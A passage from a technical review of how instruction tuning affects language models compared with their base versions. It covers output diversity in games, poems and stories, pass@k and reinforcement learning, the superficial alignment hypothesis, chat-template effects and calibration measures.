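Software can easily generate random numbers, so a model's failure to do so matters little in itself. West and Potts therefore also tested two games in which a predictable player loses. In rock-paper-scissors, an opposing program read the model's probabilities for its next move and played whatever beat the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the most likely one. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

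| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in every column, but its play was still far from random and it lost at rock-paper-scissors. The SFT model nearly matched the base model in that game but fell far behind it in hide-and-seek. All the tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show.

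An opponent that can read a model's probabilities is much harder to beat than one that has to infer the model's habits from past moves, so predictability would lower a model's scores less in an ordinary game than it did here. West and Potts also suggest that worse play could be good for safety, because unpredictable strategies are mostly useful in competitive and sometimes deceptive situations.

### Poems and the trade-off with benchmarks

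To test creative writing, West and Potts had the 70-billion-parameter models write four-line poems on everyday topics. Human judges compared pairs of poems by the base model, Llama Instruct and the full Tülu model, with five poems from each model on each of four topics. In separate sets of comparisons, judges chose the more original poem, the more pleasant poem or the one they preferred, for a total of 720 judgments.

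The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but the most pleasant poem on none. The one about coffee rated most original begins with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine". On one topic the judges liked a base poem best, but base poems ranked lowest on preference overall. Preference correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If the people who supply preference data share the judges' tastes, preference tuning will reward pleasantness but not originality.

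The poems from tuned models also resemble one another. Three of Llama Instruct's five coffee poems open with "Rich aroma fills the air", and the other two share a different first line. All five of its poems about sleep begin with "Softly". The contest is small, with four topics and three models, but the repetition is obvious even in a sample this size.

West and Potts also compared their results with scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular set of benchmarks. Models that scored higher on the leaderboard tended to do worse on the random-number and game tasks. The researchers suggest there may be a fundamental trade-off between the two sets of skills. Their evidence for this is weak because every model they tested descends from Llama 3.1. If tuning raises benchmark scores and separately makes outputs more predictable, the same correlation would appear even if a different tuning method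 could raise scores without making outputs more predictable.

### Stories

Stories have no correct distribution to compare against, as random numbers do, so researchers have to decide what makes two stories different. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) used several measures on five pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo and OLMo 2. Each model wrote 50 stories for each of 53 prompts from a Reddit forum for writers. Each story started from the first 20 tokens of a different human story, because base models otherwise often wrote repetitive text or something that wasn't a story.

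Their main measure is the Vendi Score. It starts with a matrix $K$ that holds the similarity of each pair of stories, with 1 for a story compared with itself. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/N$ for $N$ stories, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

The result is roughly the number of distinct stories in the set. Fifty identical stories score 1, and fifty with nothing in common score 50. If half the stories were copies of one text and half were copies of an unrelated text, the score would be 2. Peeperkorn and colleagues calculated it both from shared word sequences, to compare wording, and from embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), to compare content.

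Diversity fell in all five pairs on both versions of the score. This happened even when the base and tuned models received the same plain prompt, so the chat template can't fully explain the drop. Adding the template usually reduced diversity further.

Measured against human stories, the tuned models had higher precision but lower recall than the base models. Precision is the share of model stories that lie close to human ones in the embedding space, and recall is the share of human stories that lie close to model ones. The tuned models therefore wrote more stories that a person might have written, but covered less of the range that people write.

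Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, looked at what the stories were about. They had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another language model labelled each story on eight attributes, including its genre, its location and the main character's name. For each attribute they calculated the entropy of the labels,

$$H = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

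where $p(z)$ is the share of stories with label $z$. Entropy is zero if every story has the same setting and rises as the settings become more numerous and more evenly used.

The study covers Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, as one might expect from models that have learned more about the world, but larger tuned models wrote less varied ones. Asking a tuned model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one response, increased variety, but not to the base model's level.

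Springer and colleagues attribute the effect of size to how closely a model fits its post-training data. In their own training runs, models that predicted those data better wrote less varied stories, and so did models trained on more examples. If the example responses in the data cover a narrow range, a larger model will reproduce that range more accurately.

Other evidence suggests that size has the opposite effect. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) uses log-likelihoods to compare how predictable human and model writing is. Base models came closest to the human level, but the difference between base and tuned OLMo 2 models shrank from 38% at 7 billion parameters to 8% at 32 billion. It also shrank with size in OLMo 3 and Gemma 3. Both findings can be true, since a model could vary its wording a great deal while setting every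 story in the same village. The findings also come from different model families, so it remains unclear whether larger models generally lose more variety.

### Attempts to restore variety

Peeperkorn and colleagues tried to recover the lost diversity without any retraining. Their method, conformative decoding, runs the tuned model and its base model together and scores each possible next token as

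$$\gamma \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x) + (1-\gamma) \log p_{\text{base}}(x).$$

Here $\gamma$ is 0.5, which gives the two models equal weight. The next token must come from the smallest set of tokens that covers at least 95% of the tuned model's probability. Suppose the tuned model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the base model gives the first two 0.40 and 0.30. The first two tokens cover 98% of the tuned model's probability, so the third is ruled out, whatever probability the base model gives it. The second token's chance rises from 8% to about 20%.

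This rule keeps the text coherent, but it also limits the gain, because the base model has no influence wherever the tuned model gives a single token more than 95% of the probability. Diversity rose modestly in four of the five pairs, and precision did not fall. On Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost the least diversity, the method did not increase the variety of stories written for the same prompt. The method also requires running two models at once, and the tests used automatic measures and no human readers.

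Springer and colleagues changed the training instead. They treat writing as two steps, choosing what to write about ($z$) and then writing it ($y$) in response to a prompt ($x$):

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z).$$

Ordinary SFT changes both steps. Their method is meant to change the writing, $Q$, while keeping the range of choices, $R$, that the model learned in pretraining. They insert short tags, such as topic, location and characters, before each passage of the pretraining text. The SFT examples also have tags before each response, but the loss excludes almost all the tag tokens, so training does little to directly change which tags the model chooses. To answer a request, the model first writes tags and then a response that fits them.

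The researchers trained their own models to test this. At 2.5 billion parameters, story entropy was 8.56 for the ordinary base model, 6.88 after standard SFT and 8.30 with the new method. The new method therefore recovered about 85% of the entropy lost in standard SFT. At 1 billion parameters, it recovered about 56%. Its average scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks were within about 1.5 points of standard SFT's at every size. Most of the benefit disappeared if the pretraining data had no tags, so developers can't simply apply the method to a model already pretrained without them.

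A later method works on existing tuned models. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) generates training text by switching between a base model and its tuned version, and puts special tokens around the base model's passages. It then fine-tunes the tuned model on this text, so that the model learns to insert those tokens itself and write more freely after them. Human judges rated the resulting model's stories more creative than the ordinary tuned model's in 70.3% of comparisons. Quality fell somewhat. For Llama 3.1 8B, an automatic rating of the stories' relevance to the prompt dropped from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5.

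### Grammar and style

Tuned models also write in a different style from base models, usually one further from human writing. In the continuation test described earlier, Milička and colleagues scored texts on six dimensions that the linguist Douglas Biber derived from 67 features of grammar and vocabulary. One dimension runs from involved, conversational prose to informational prose, and another measures how narrative a text is. They compared each model's continuations with the human originals, using the difference between the two halves of each human text as a baseline.

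The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts in English. Its average shift in style was about as large as the shift between the two halves of the originals. The older davinci-002 also did well, particularly on how far a text relies on its situation to make references clear instead of spelling them out, a dimension that most other models got wrong. Most models made the prose more informational and its references more explicit. The tuned models generally did worse, even though their prompts asked them to match the style. The tuned Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, where its output scored nearly the same on two of the dimensions regardless of the original style.

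The system prompt also influences style. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under a short prompt. In this study, base models had an advantage only in English, since neither davinci-002 nor the base Llama produced usable Czech.

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), which used a similar design, also found larger differences from human writing in instruction-tuned models than in base models, and the differences persisted in larger models. According to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the tuned models used present participial clauses ("Closing the door, she sighed") two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalizations, such as "the completion of the task" instead of "they completed the task", 1.5 to 2 times as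 often.

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* reports that newer instruction-tuned models write news text with less varied grammar, and especially less varied vocabulary, than older models without instruction tuning. Human news writing changed little over the same period. But the two generations differ in far more than tuning, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of matched base and tuned models.

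### Real-world frequencies

A benchmark of real-world statistics gives some evidence that tuned models are not generally worse at matching probabilities, despite the random-number results. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) uses large surveys and official statistics to test whether models' answers match frequencies in the US population. One question is whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. The researchers compare the probability the model gives to "yes" with the share of 16-year-olds in a national survey who have used it.

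A score of 100 means a model's answers are statistically indistinguishable from the survey data. On the yes-or-no tasks used to compare base and tuned models, a score of zero means the model did no better than either splitting its probability evenly or always giving the more common answer. A model therefore can't score well just by being more varied or more decisive.

Plečko and colleagues compared five pairs of base and tuned models, from the Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek families, on 94 tasks. In all five pairs, the tuned model did at least as well as its base version. Tuning sometimes lowered the score on individual tasks, but it more often raised a score from zero to above zero. In their main text, they describe the effect more cautiously, as no substantial change.

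The caution seems right, because all the scores were low. The best open models averaged 17 or 33 out of 100, depending on how the researchers asked the question. Assigning every group the population average would have scored 46 on the subset of tasks where the researchers tried it. The questions also had lettered options and no solved examples, a format that may favor tuned models. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning erases what a base model has learned about frequencies.

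*UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests models on sampling from specified distributions, found a similar result in three pairs. Tuning slightly improved the match on one statistical test but reduced diversity in most cases. The base models sometimes produced values impossible under the distribution, and the tuned models did so less often.

### When variety is only error

An impossible value makes a set of outputs more diverse without making it more useful. Ansari's random-number study avoids this problem by measuring the spread among valid answers only and reporting separately how often each model gives one. The base version of Gemma 3 1B gave a valid answer only 34% of the time. The base OLMo 2 7B did so 99.5% of the time, and its valid answers were still the most evenly spread of any model's. So for OLMo 2, at least, the variety didn't come from failing to follow the request.

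This is harder to judge for stories. Springer and colleagues note that many base-model outputs are poor or off topic, and their entropy measure counts an unusual setting equally whether the story is good or off topic. Some of the diversity that tuning removes is therefore no loss. A fairer measure would count only variety among acceptable outputs.

The value of variety also depends on how people use the model. If a question has one right answer, different answers mean that some are wrong. A person who asks for a single poem gains nothing from the others the model might have written, so a reliably pleasant poem may be better. Variety does help a writer who wants twenty ideas to choose from. It also helps readers if thousands of people ask the same model for stories, since otherwise readers will keep meeting the same plots and characters.

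### What finished pairs leave open about the cause

Most of these comparisons cover post-training as a whole. The Tülu results suggest that its stages may differ in their effects, since the SFT model stayed closest to the base model in most of West and Potts's tests. Peeperkorn and colleagues found the largest drop after DPO in both OLMo families they traced, though the order of the stages makes it hard to attribute the drop to any one of them.

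The training data could also be responsible, whatever the training method. Springer and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning 2.5-billion-parameter models on three sets of about 200,000 synthetic stories each, which differed only in whether they covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After standard SFT, models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. The training method was the same for each set, so the narrower data must have caused the narrower output.

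Reward training can narrow a model's output even when the data are varied, because of the objective described earlier. More varied examples could fix narrow data but wouldn't change that objective. Most released models have been trained both on examples and with rewards, so we can't tell how much of the lost variety is due to each by comparing a base model with its finished instruction-tuned version.

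## Whether tuning adds ability or makes existing ability reliable

An instruction-tuned model usually solves more problems on the first attempt than its base model does. It may have learned to solve problems that the base model never could, or it may now reliably solve problems that the base model solved only sometimes. Researchers distinguish these cases by sampling many answers to the same problem, which also shows how much variety a model has lost. The Olmo 3 checkpoints allow both measurements at each stage of training.

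### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt from all 13 checkpoints, on 15 tasks that include summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They measured diversity in four ways: the number of distinct word sequences, the average distance between the answers' embeddings, whether the answers contradict one another according to a classifier, and the Vendi Score. They deleted the Think models' reasoning first, so the measures cover only final answers.

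The table gives the changes in embedding distance as percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The −38 for Instruct is relative to the base model. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, so this stage raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. DPO then removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, perhaps because Instruct had more left.

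Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths to the training data. Think's SFT examples came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying only the number of sources.

A theoretical result supports the explanation. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure diversity by $C$, the probability that two answers to the same prompt coincide. If $p$ is the distribution that the training data come from and $q$ is the model's distribution, then

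$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

SFT brings a model closer to its training data, so the model's diversity must rise or fall towards that of the data. The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this fine-tuning, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough data, all four came close to the human level. By the same reasoning, a model that closely fits the output of two teachers will be about as varied as those teachers.

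RL-Zero's 93% doesn't show that reward training is harmless to variety, because these models changed little in other ways too. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, they got 50% to 61% right on the first attempt, against 56% for the base model.

The lost variety is in meaning more than in wording. On story prompts, the Think model's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi Score fell from 6.9 distinct stories in 16 to 2.6. GPT-4.1 mini, the language model used as judge, preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. It may favor some styles over others, but a margin this wide suggests that many of the base model's stories were bad.

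### Answering without reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues used the empty reasoning block described earlier to test whether the Think models give similar answers because they reason before answering or because training changed their weights. Accuracy fell from 93% to 75% on GSM8K and from 51% to 20% on a set of geometry problems, but diversity stayed about the same on most tasks. They conclude that the changes to the weights caused the loss of diversity.

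The paper's claim that diversity did not recover on any task is too strong. When the finished Think model summarized Reddit posts without reasoning, the embedding distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the judge preferred these summaries to the reference summaries only 12.5% of the time, down from 38%, so much of the recovered variety may have come from bad summaries.

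### Fewer errors or fewer kinds of correct answer

On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues distinguished between losing diversity because there were fewer kinds of mistakes and losing it because there were fewer different correct answers. They measured diversity among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones, and calculated how much of the loss remained.

The split depended on the task. On IFEval, which tests precise formatting instructions, 83% of the loss of variety remained among correct answers. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics and 38% on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. On HumanEval, another set of Python problems, it was under 10%, so nearly all the lost variety was code that didn't work.

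These shares are approximate. The correct-only measure includes only problems the model solved at least twice, and a base model does that on fewer problems than a tuned one, so the two figures are based on partly different sets of problems.

### One attempt and sixteen

On GSM8K, the base model is right 56% of the time on its first attempt and the Think model 93%. But every checkpoint solves between 94% and 97% of the problems under pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is right (pass@k is the same measure for $k$ attempts). Tuning therefore hardly changed which of these problems the model could solve, but it made each attempt much more likely to be right.

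It is tempting to calculate pass@k from the accuracy of one attempt. If every problem had the same chance $p$ of being solved, the result would be

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.56$ and $k = 16$, this predicts one failure in about 500,000 problems, but the base model failed on about one in 19.

The formula overestimates pass@k because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its average is 50%, so the formula predicts a pass@4 of 94%. But four attempts solve nearly all of the easy half and only 34% of the hard half, for a total of 67%. Extra attempts add little on the easy half because the model usually solves those problems on the first try. Mathematically, $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$, so its average over problems is never lower than its value at the average $p$.

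Researchers therefore estimate pass@k for each problem separately. They draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and average over problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The ratio is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If 2 of the 16 answers are correct, the chance that four picks are all wrong is 1,001/1,820, or 55%, so pass@4 is 45%.

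The GSM8K results most clearly support the view that tuning only adds reliability. On the geometry problems, however, the base model reached 50% in 16 attempts and the Instruct model reached 63%. On IFEval, the base model reached 74% and Think reached 92%. These gaps remained after 16 attempts, though more attempts might close them.

The largest gap, on HumanEval, is also the least trustworthy. In 16 attempts, the base model reached 14% and Instruct 98%. On MBPP, which also asks for short Python programs, they scored about the same, at 54% and 53%. One RL-Zero model trained on code reached 90% on HumanEval without any gain on MBPP. Most likely, the base model often wrote its HumanEval answers in a form that the test program couldn't run. HumanEval also overlaps with the post-training data by 15% to 30%.

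A high pass@k has limited practical use because someone still has to find the correct answer among the wrong ones. A majority vote avoids this search by taking the most common answer. On GSM8K, voting over 16 attempts raised the base model's score from 56% to 80%, closing most of the gap with Think, and raised Think's own score by only 0.4 points. Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, it lowered the base model's score from 10.0% to 8.6%.

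### Hundreds of attempts

With enough attempts per problem, a base model can solve more problems than the same model after reasoning training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained directly from them by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

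The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and tested it during training. They based the rewards on the training half of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and the scores below come from problems held back for testing. They did not use MATH500 in training.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
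| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

First-attempt accuracy kept rising while the range of problems the model could solve shrank. Some of the early rise may come from better formatting, since the base model had no solved examples in its prompt and often wrote unformatted or nonsensical answers.

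Much of this pattern arises because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all wrong. If the model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a group of eight includes a correct one only about 3% of the time. The model therefore learns mainly from problems it already solves fairly often. As training makes the usual solutions more likely, it can make rare ones that worked on other problems less likely. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained version 19, all of them among the base model's 23. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's did not make up the difference.

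Yue and colleagues state their result more firmly than some of their figures support. After 150 training steps, the trained model still outperformed the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts. Models trained with three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried also matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on the Omni-MATH test problems. Their code and image experiments started from models that were already tuned, so only their mathematics experiments compare a true base model with a version trained for reasoning.

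A model could also reach the right answer by luck, because an AIME answer is always a whole number from 0 to 999 and a thousand guesses could easily include it. To check, the researchers read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for 5 of 6 on AIME, after they set aside one unclear case.

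Their standard for a valid solution seems to have been lenient, though. They print two base-model solutions as examples of correct reasoning. One, to a problem about the belongings of 900 residents, reaches the right answer of 73 through two errors that cancel out. The model adds up the belongings to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

### Training that does extend ability

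Post-training can add ability when it brings in something from outside the model. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the long reasoning of its larger R1 model. It clearly outperformed its base model at every number of attempts tested. Olmo 3 Think also learned from other models' reasoning, so its lead over its base model on geometry may partly reflect new ability.

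Reinforcement learning may be able to do the same if the model first gets some help with hard problems. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. They chose 10 that the model rarely solved and 10 that it had just failed to solve, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems. Then they ran ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the whole cycle three times.

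Across five starting models, pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions are an outside source of ability, so the models did not extend their range through trial and error alone. But there were only a few dozen solutions, compared with millions of examples in a typical SFT set, and it would be surprising if they accounted for the whole gain. At least three of the five starting models were already tuned, so the result is weaker evidence about base models than its size suggests.

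Cai and colleagues also cite more optimistic work by others. Some of it found that reinforcement learning improves reasoning when the measure checks the reasoning as well as the answer. Another study found that longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues blame current methods, and suggest that better exploration or several rounds of feedback might give different results. Their evidence is best read as describing what common training recipes did to open models of up to 32 billion parameters in early 2025, rather than a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

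### Whether tuning mostly teaches a format

An older and broader claim is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named in *LIMA*. They hypothesized that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that post-training teaches it which format to use with people.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. On 300 prompts, people judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. It also beat a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples. This shows that a small amount of good data can produce an assistant whose answers people like. It is weaker evidence about ability, because people may prefer an answer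 for its style, and they still preferred GPT-4's answers 57% of the time.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) tested the hypothesis more directly by comparing the token probabilities of base models and their tuned versions. According to *ABC Align* (2024), it found that tuning affected a small set of mostly stylistic tokens, such as transitional words and safety disclaimers. *The Unlocking Spell* also introduced URIAL, which gets a base model to act as an assistant without further training by giving it a prompt with instructions and a few examples. But a count of changed tokens can understate a change in behavior. If tuning changes an opening "Yes" to "No", the rest of the answer will be different, even if both models would choose the same later tokens when given the same opening.

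Critics soon pointed to tasks where a little tuning is not enough. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that performance on many tasks keeps improving as the number of tuning examples grows well beyond a handful. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that changing only a model's last layer, which converts its internal state into token probabilities, could not produce good results on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K.

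The two sides partly disagreed about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to measure it by the amount of information one has to add to a pretrained model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

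the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. The program could contain a prompt, a set of training examples or some adjustments to the weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers tried many programs of each kind and recorded the shortest that worked.

The checkpoints of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 came from the end of the first stage of pretraining. For Olmo 3, this is before midtraining adds instruction data, so the checkpoint is closer to a pure text predictor than the finished base model is. With a bare prompt, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Programs this small can hardly contain the arithmetic and language skills the problems require, so the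 model must already have had most of what it needed.

The best scores are harder to explain as existing ability made reliable. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get at most 58.4% on GSM8K from the pretrained SmolLM3, using programs of around six gigabytes, and 82.8% from the post-trained version. For post-trained models in general, making the program larger than about a kilobyte made little difference. Post-training made a strong score much easier to reach, but it also raised the best score by 24 points. Some of this gain could come from direct practice, since both models' post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

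Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends on the target score. On many tasks, a model needs very little beyond pretraining to score decently, but it can need a lot more to reach the best scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately don't set a threshold for how short the program must be or how high the score must be, which makes their version useful for comparing tasks but hard to refute.

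### What the chat template does

If tuning partly teaches a model to behave differently in a particular format, removing the format should undo part of the change. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and tested it with and without its chat template. They also tuned a second copy on instructions with no template. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

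| Model and prompt | GSM8K | IFEval | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.2 | 18.0 | 25.6 |
| Tuned with template, tested with it | 39.4 | 30.9 | 16.5 |
| Tuned with template, tested without it | 23.9 | 16.5 | 30.5 |
| Tuned and tested without template | 43.6 | 31.4 | 12.8 |

Without the template, the tuned model fell to slightly below the base model on mathematics and instruction following. On HumanEval, where the prompt already contains the start of a program, the tuned model did better without the template. The copy tuned without a template kept the gains on mathematics and instruction following, so those gains depend on the prompt looking like the training data, not on the special tokens themselves.

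The template also reduces variety. Yun and colleagues gave five released tuned models the same requests with the full template and as plain text, on nine tasks. The plain prompt produced more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average embedding distance between completions of the same short story was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 with the plain prompt. In response to requests for random news headlines, the templated answers were overwhelmingly about science, while answers to the plain prompt also covered sports, health and politics.

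Replacing the special tokens with meaningless ones or using the plain words "user" and "assistant" increased variety only a little. Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than without it. Asking the model to be creative usually produced less variety than dropping the template.

This need not conflict with the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that the loss of variety is in the weights, because their test removed the reasoning but kept the chat template. The weights can store a narrow way of answering that the template brings out most strongly. The template accounts for only part of the loss, since tuned models remain less varied than their base models even with a plain prompt, as the story comparisons showed.

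On a set of 805 general requests, dropping the template consistently lowered the score a reward model gave to the best of several answers from the tuned model. The copy tuned without a template scored higher than the templated model, and its answers were more varied on eight of the nine tasks. This suggests that developers could avoid some of the loss of variety by changing how they format SFT data. But the diversity scores count bad answers along with good ones, and Yun and colleagues did not measure the base model's diversity on these tasks, so it is unclear how much of the original variety this would preserve.

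## How well each type's confidence matches its accuracy

When base models answer a question directly, their confidence usually matches their accuracy fairly well. Instruction-tuned models are usually overconfident, even though they get more answers right. How overconfident they are depends on how developers trained them, and on how researchers prompt them and measure their confidence.

### Measuring calibration

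Researchers can measure a model's confidence by the probability of its answer token, by how often its sampled answers agree, or by a number the model writes when asked for its confidence. With each measure, the model is calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence are right, and so on. If only 70 of 100 answers given with 90% confidence are right, the model is overconfident, with a gap of 0.2 between its confidence and its accuracy.

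Confidence varies from answer to answer, so researchers sort the answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. If the model above also gives 300 answers with 60% confidence and gets 180 right, that bin has no gap, and the error over all 400 answers is 0.05.

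Calibration errors from different papers are hard to compare because researchers calculate them differently. They may use confidence bins of equal width or put the same number of answers in each bin, and they may count only the model's chosen answer or every option in a multiple-choice question. If every option counts, a model that gives each of four options 25% has a calibration error of zero, even though it does no better than guessing.

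### Why calibration is not error detection

A calibrated model's confidence may not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 70% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

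AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation. It is the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

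*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) describes the opposite case, a model with 0.9 confidence in every right answer and 0.8 in every wrong one. The table compares the two models, assuming both are right 70% of the time.

| Confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
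| 0.9 if right, 0.8 if wrong | 0.31 | 1 | 0.20 |

The badly calibrated model is much more useful for finding errors, since a cut-off at 0.85 would catch all of them. The Brier scores are nearly the same and don't show this difference.

Real models can also have a good AUROC but poor calibration. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports a model with an AUROC of 0.811 and a calibration error of 0.331. Across the models in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025), AUROC and calibration error were almost uncorrelated (−0.147).

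Some papers use "calibration" both for how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy and for how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for example, sets out to improve calibration but evaluates it by AUROC, which measures only the separation. A claim that tuning harms calibration therefore doesn't by itself mean that a tuned model is worse at finding its mistakes.

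### Early findings

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested Anthropic base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. It got much worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above". The models seem to have been better at comparing the listed options than at judging that all of them were wrong.

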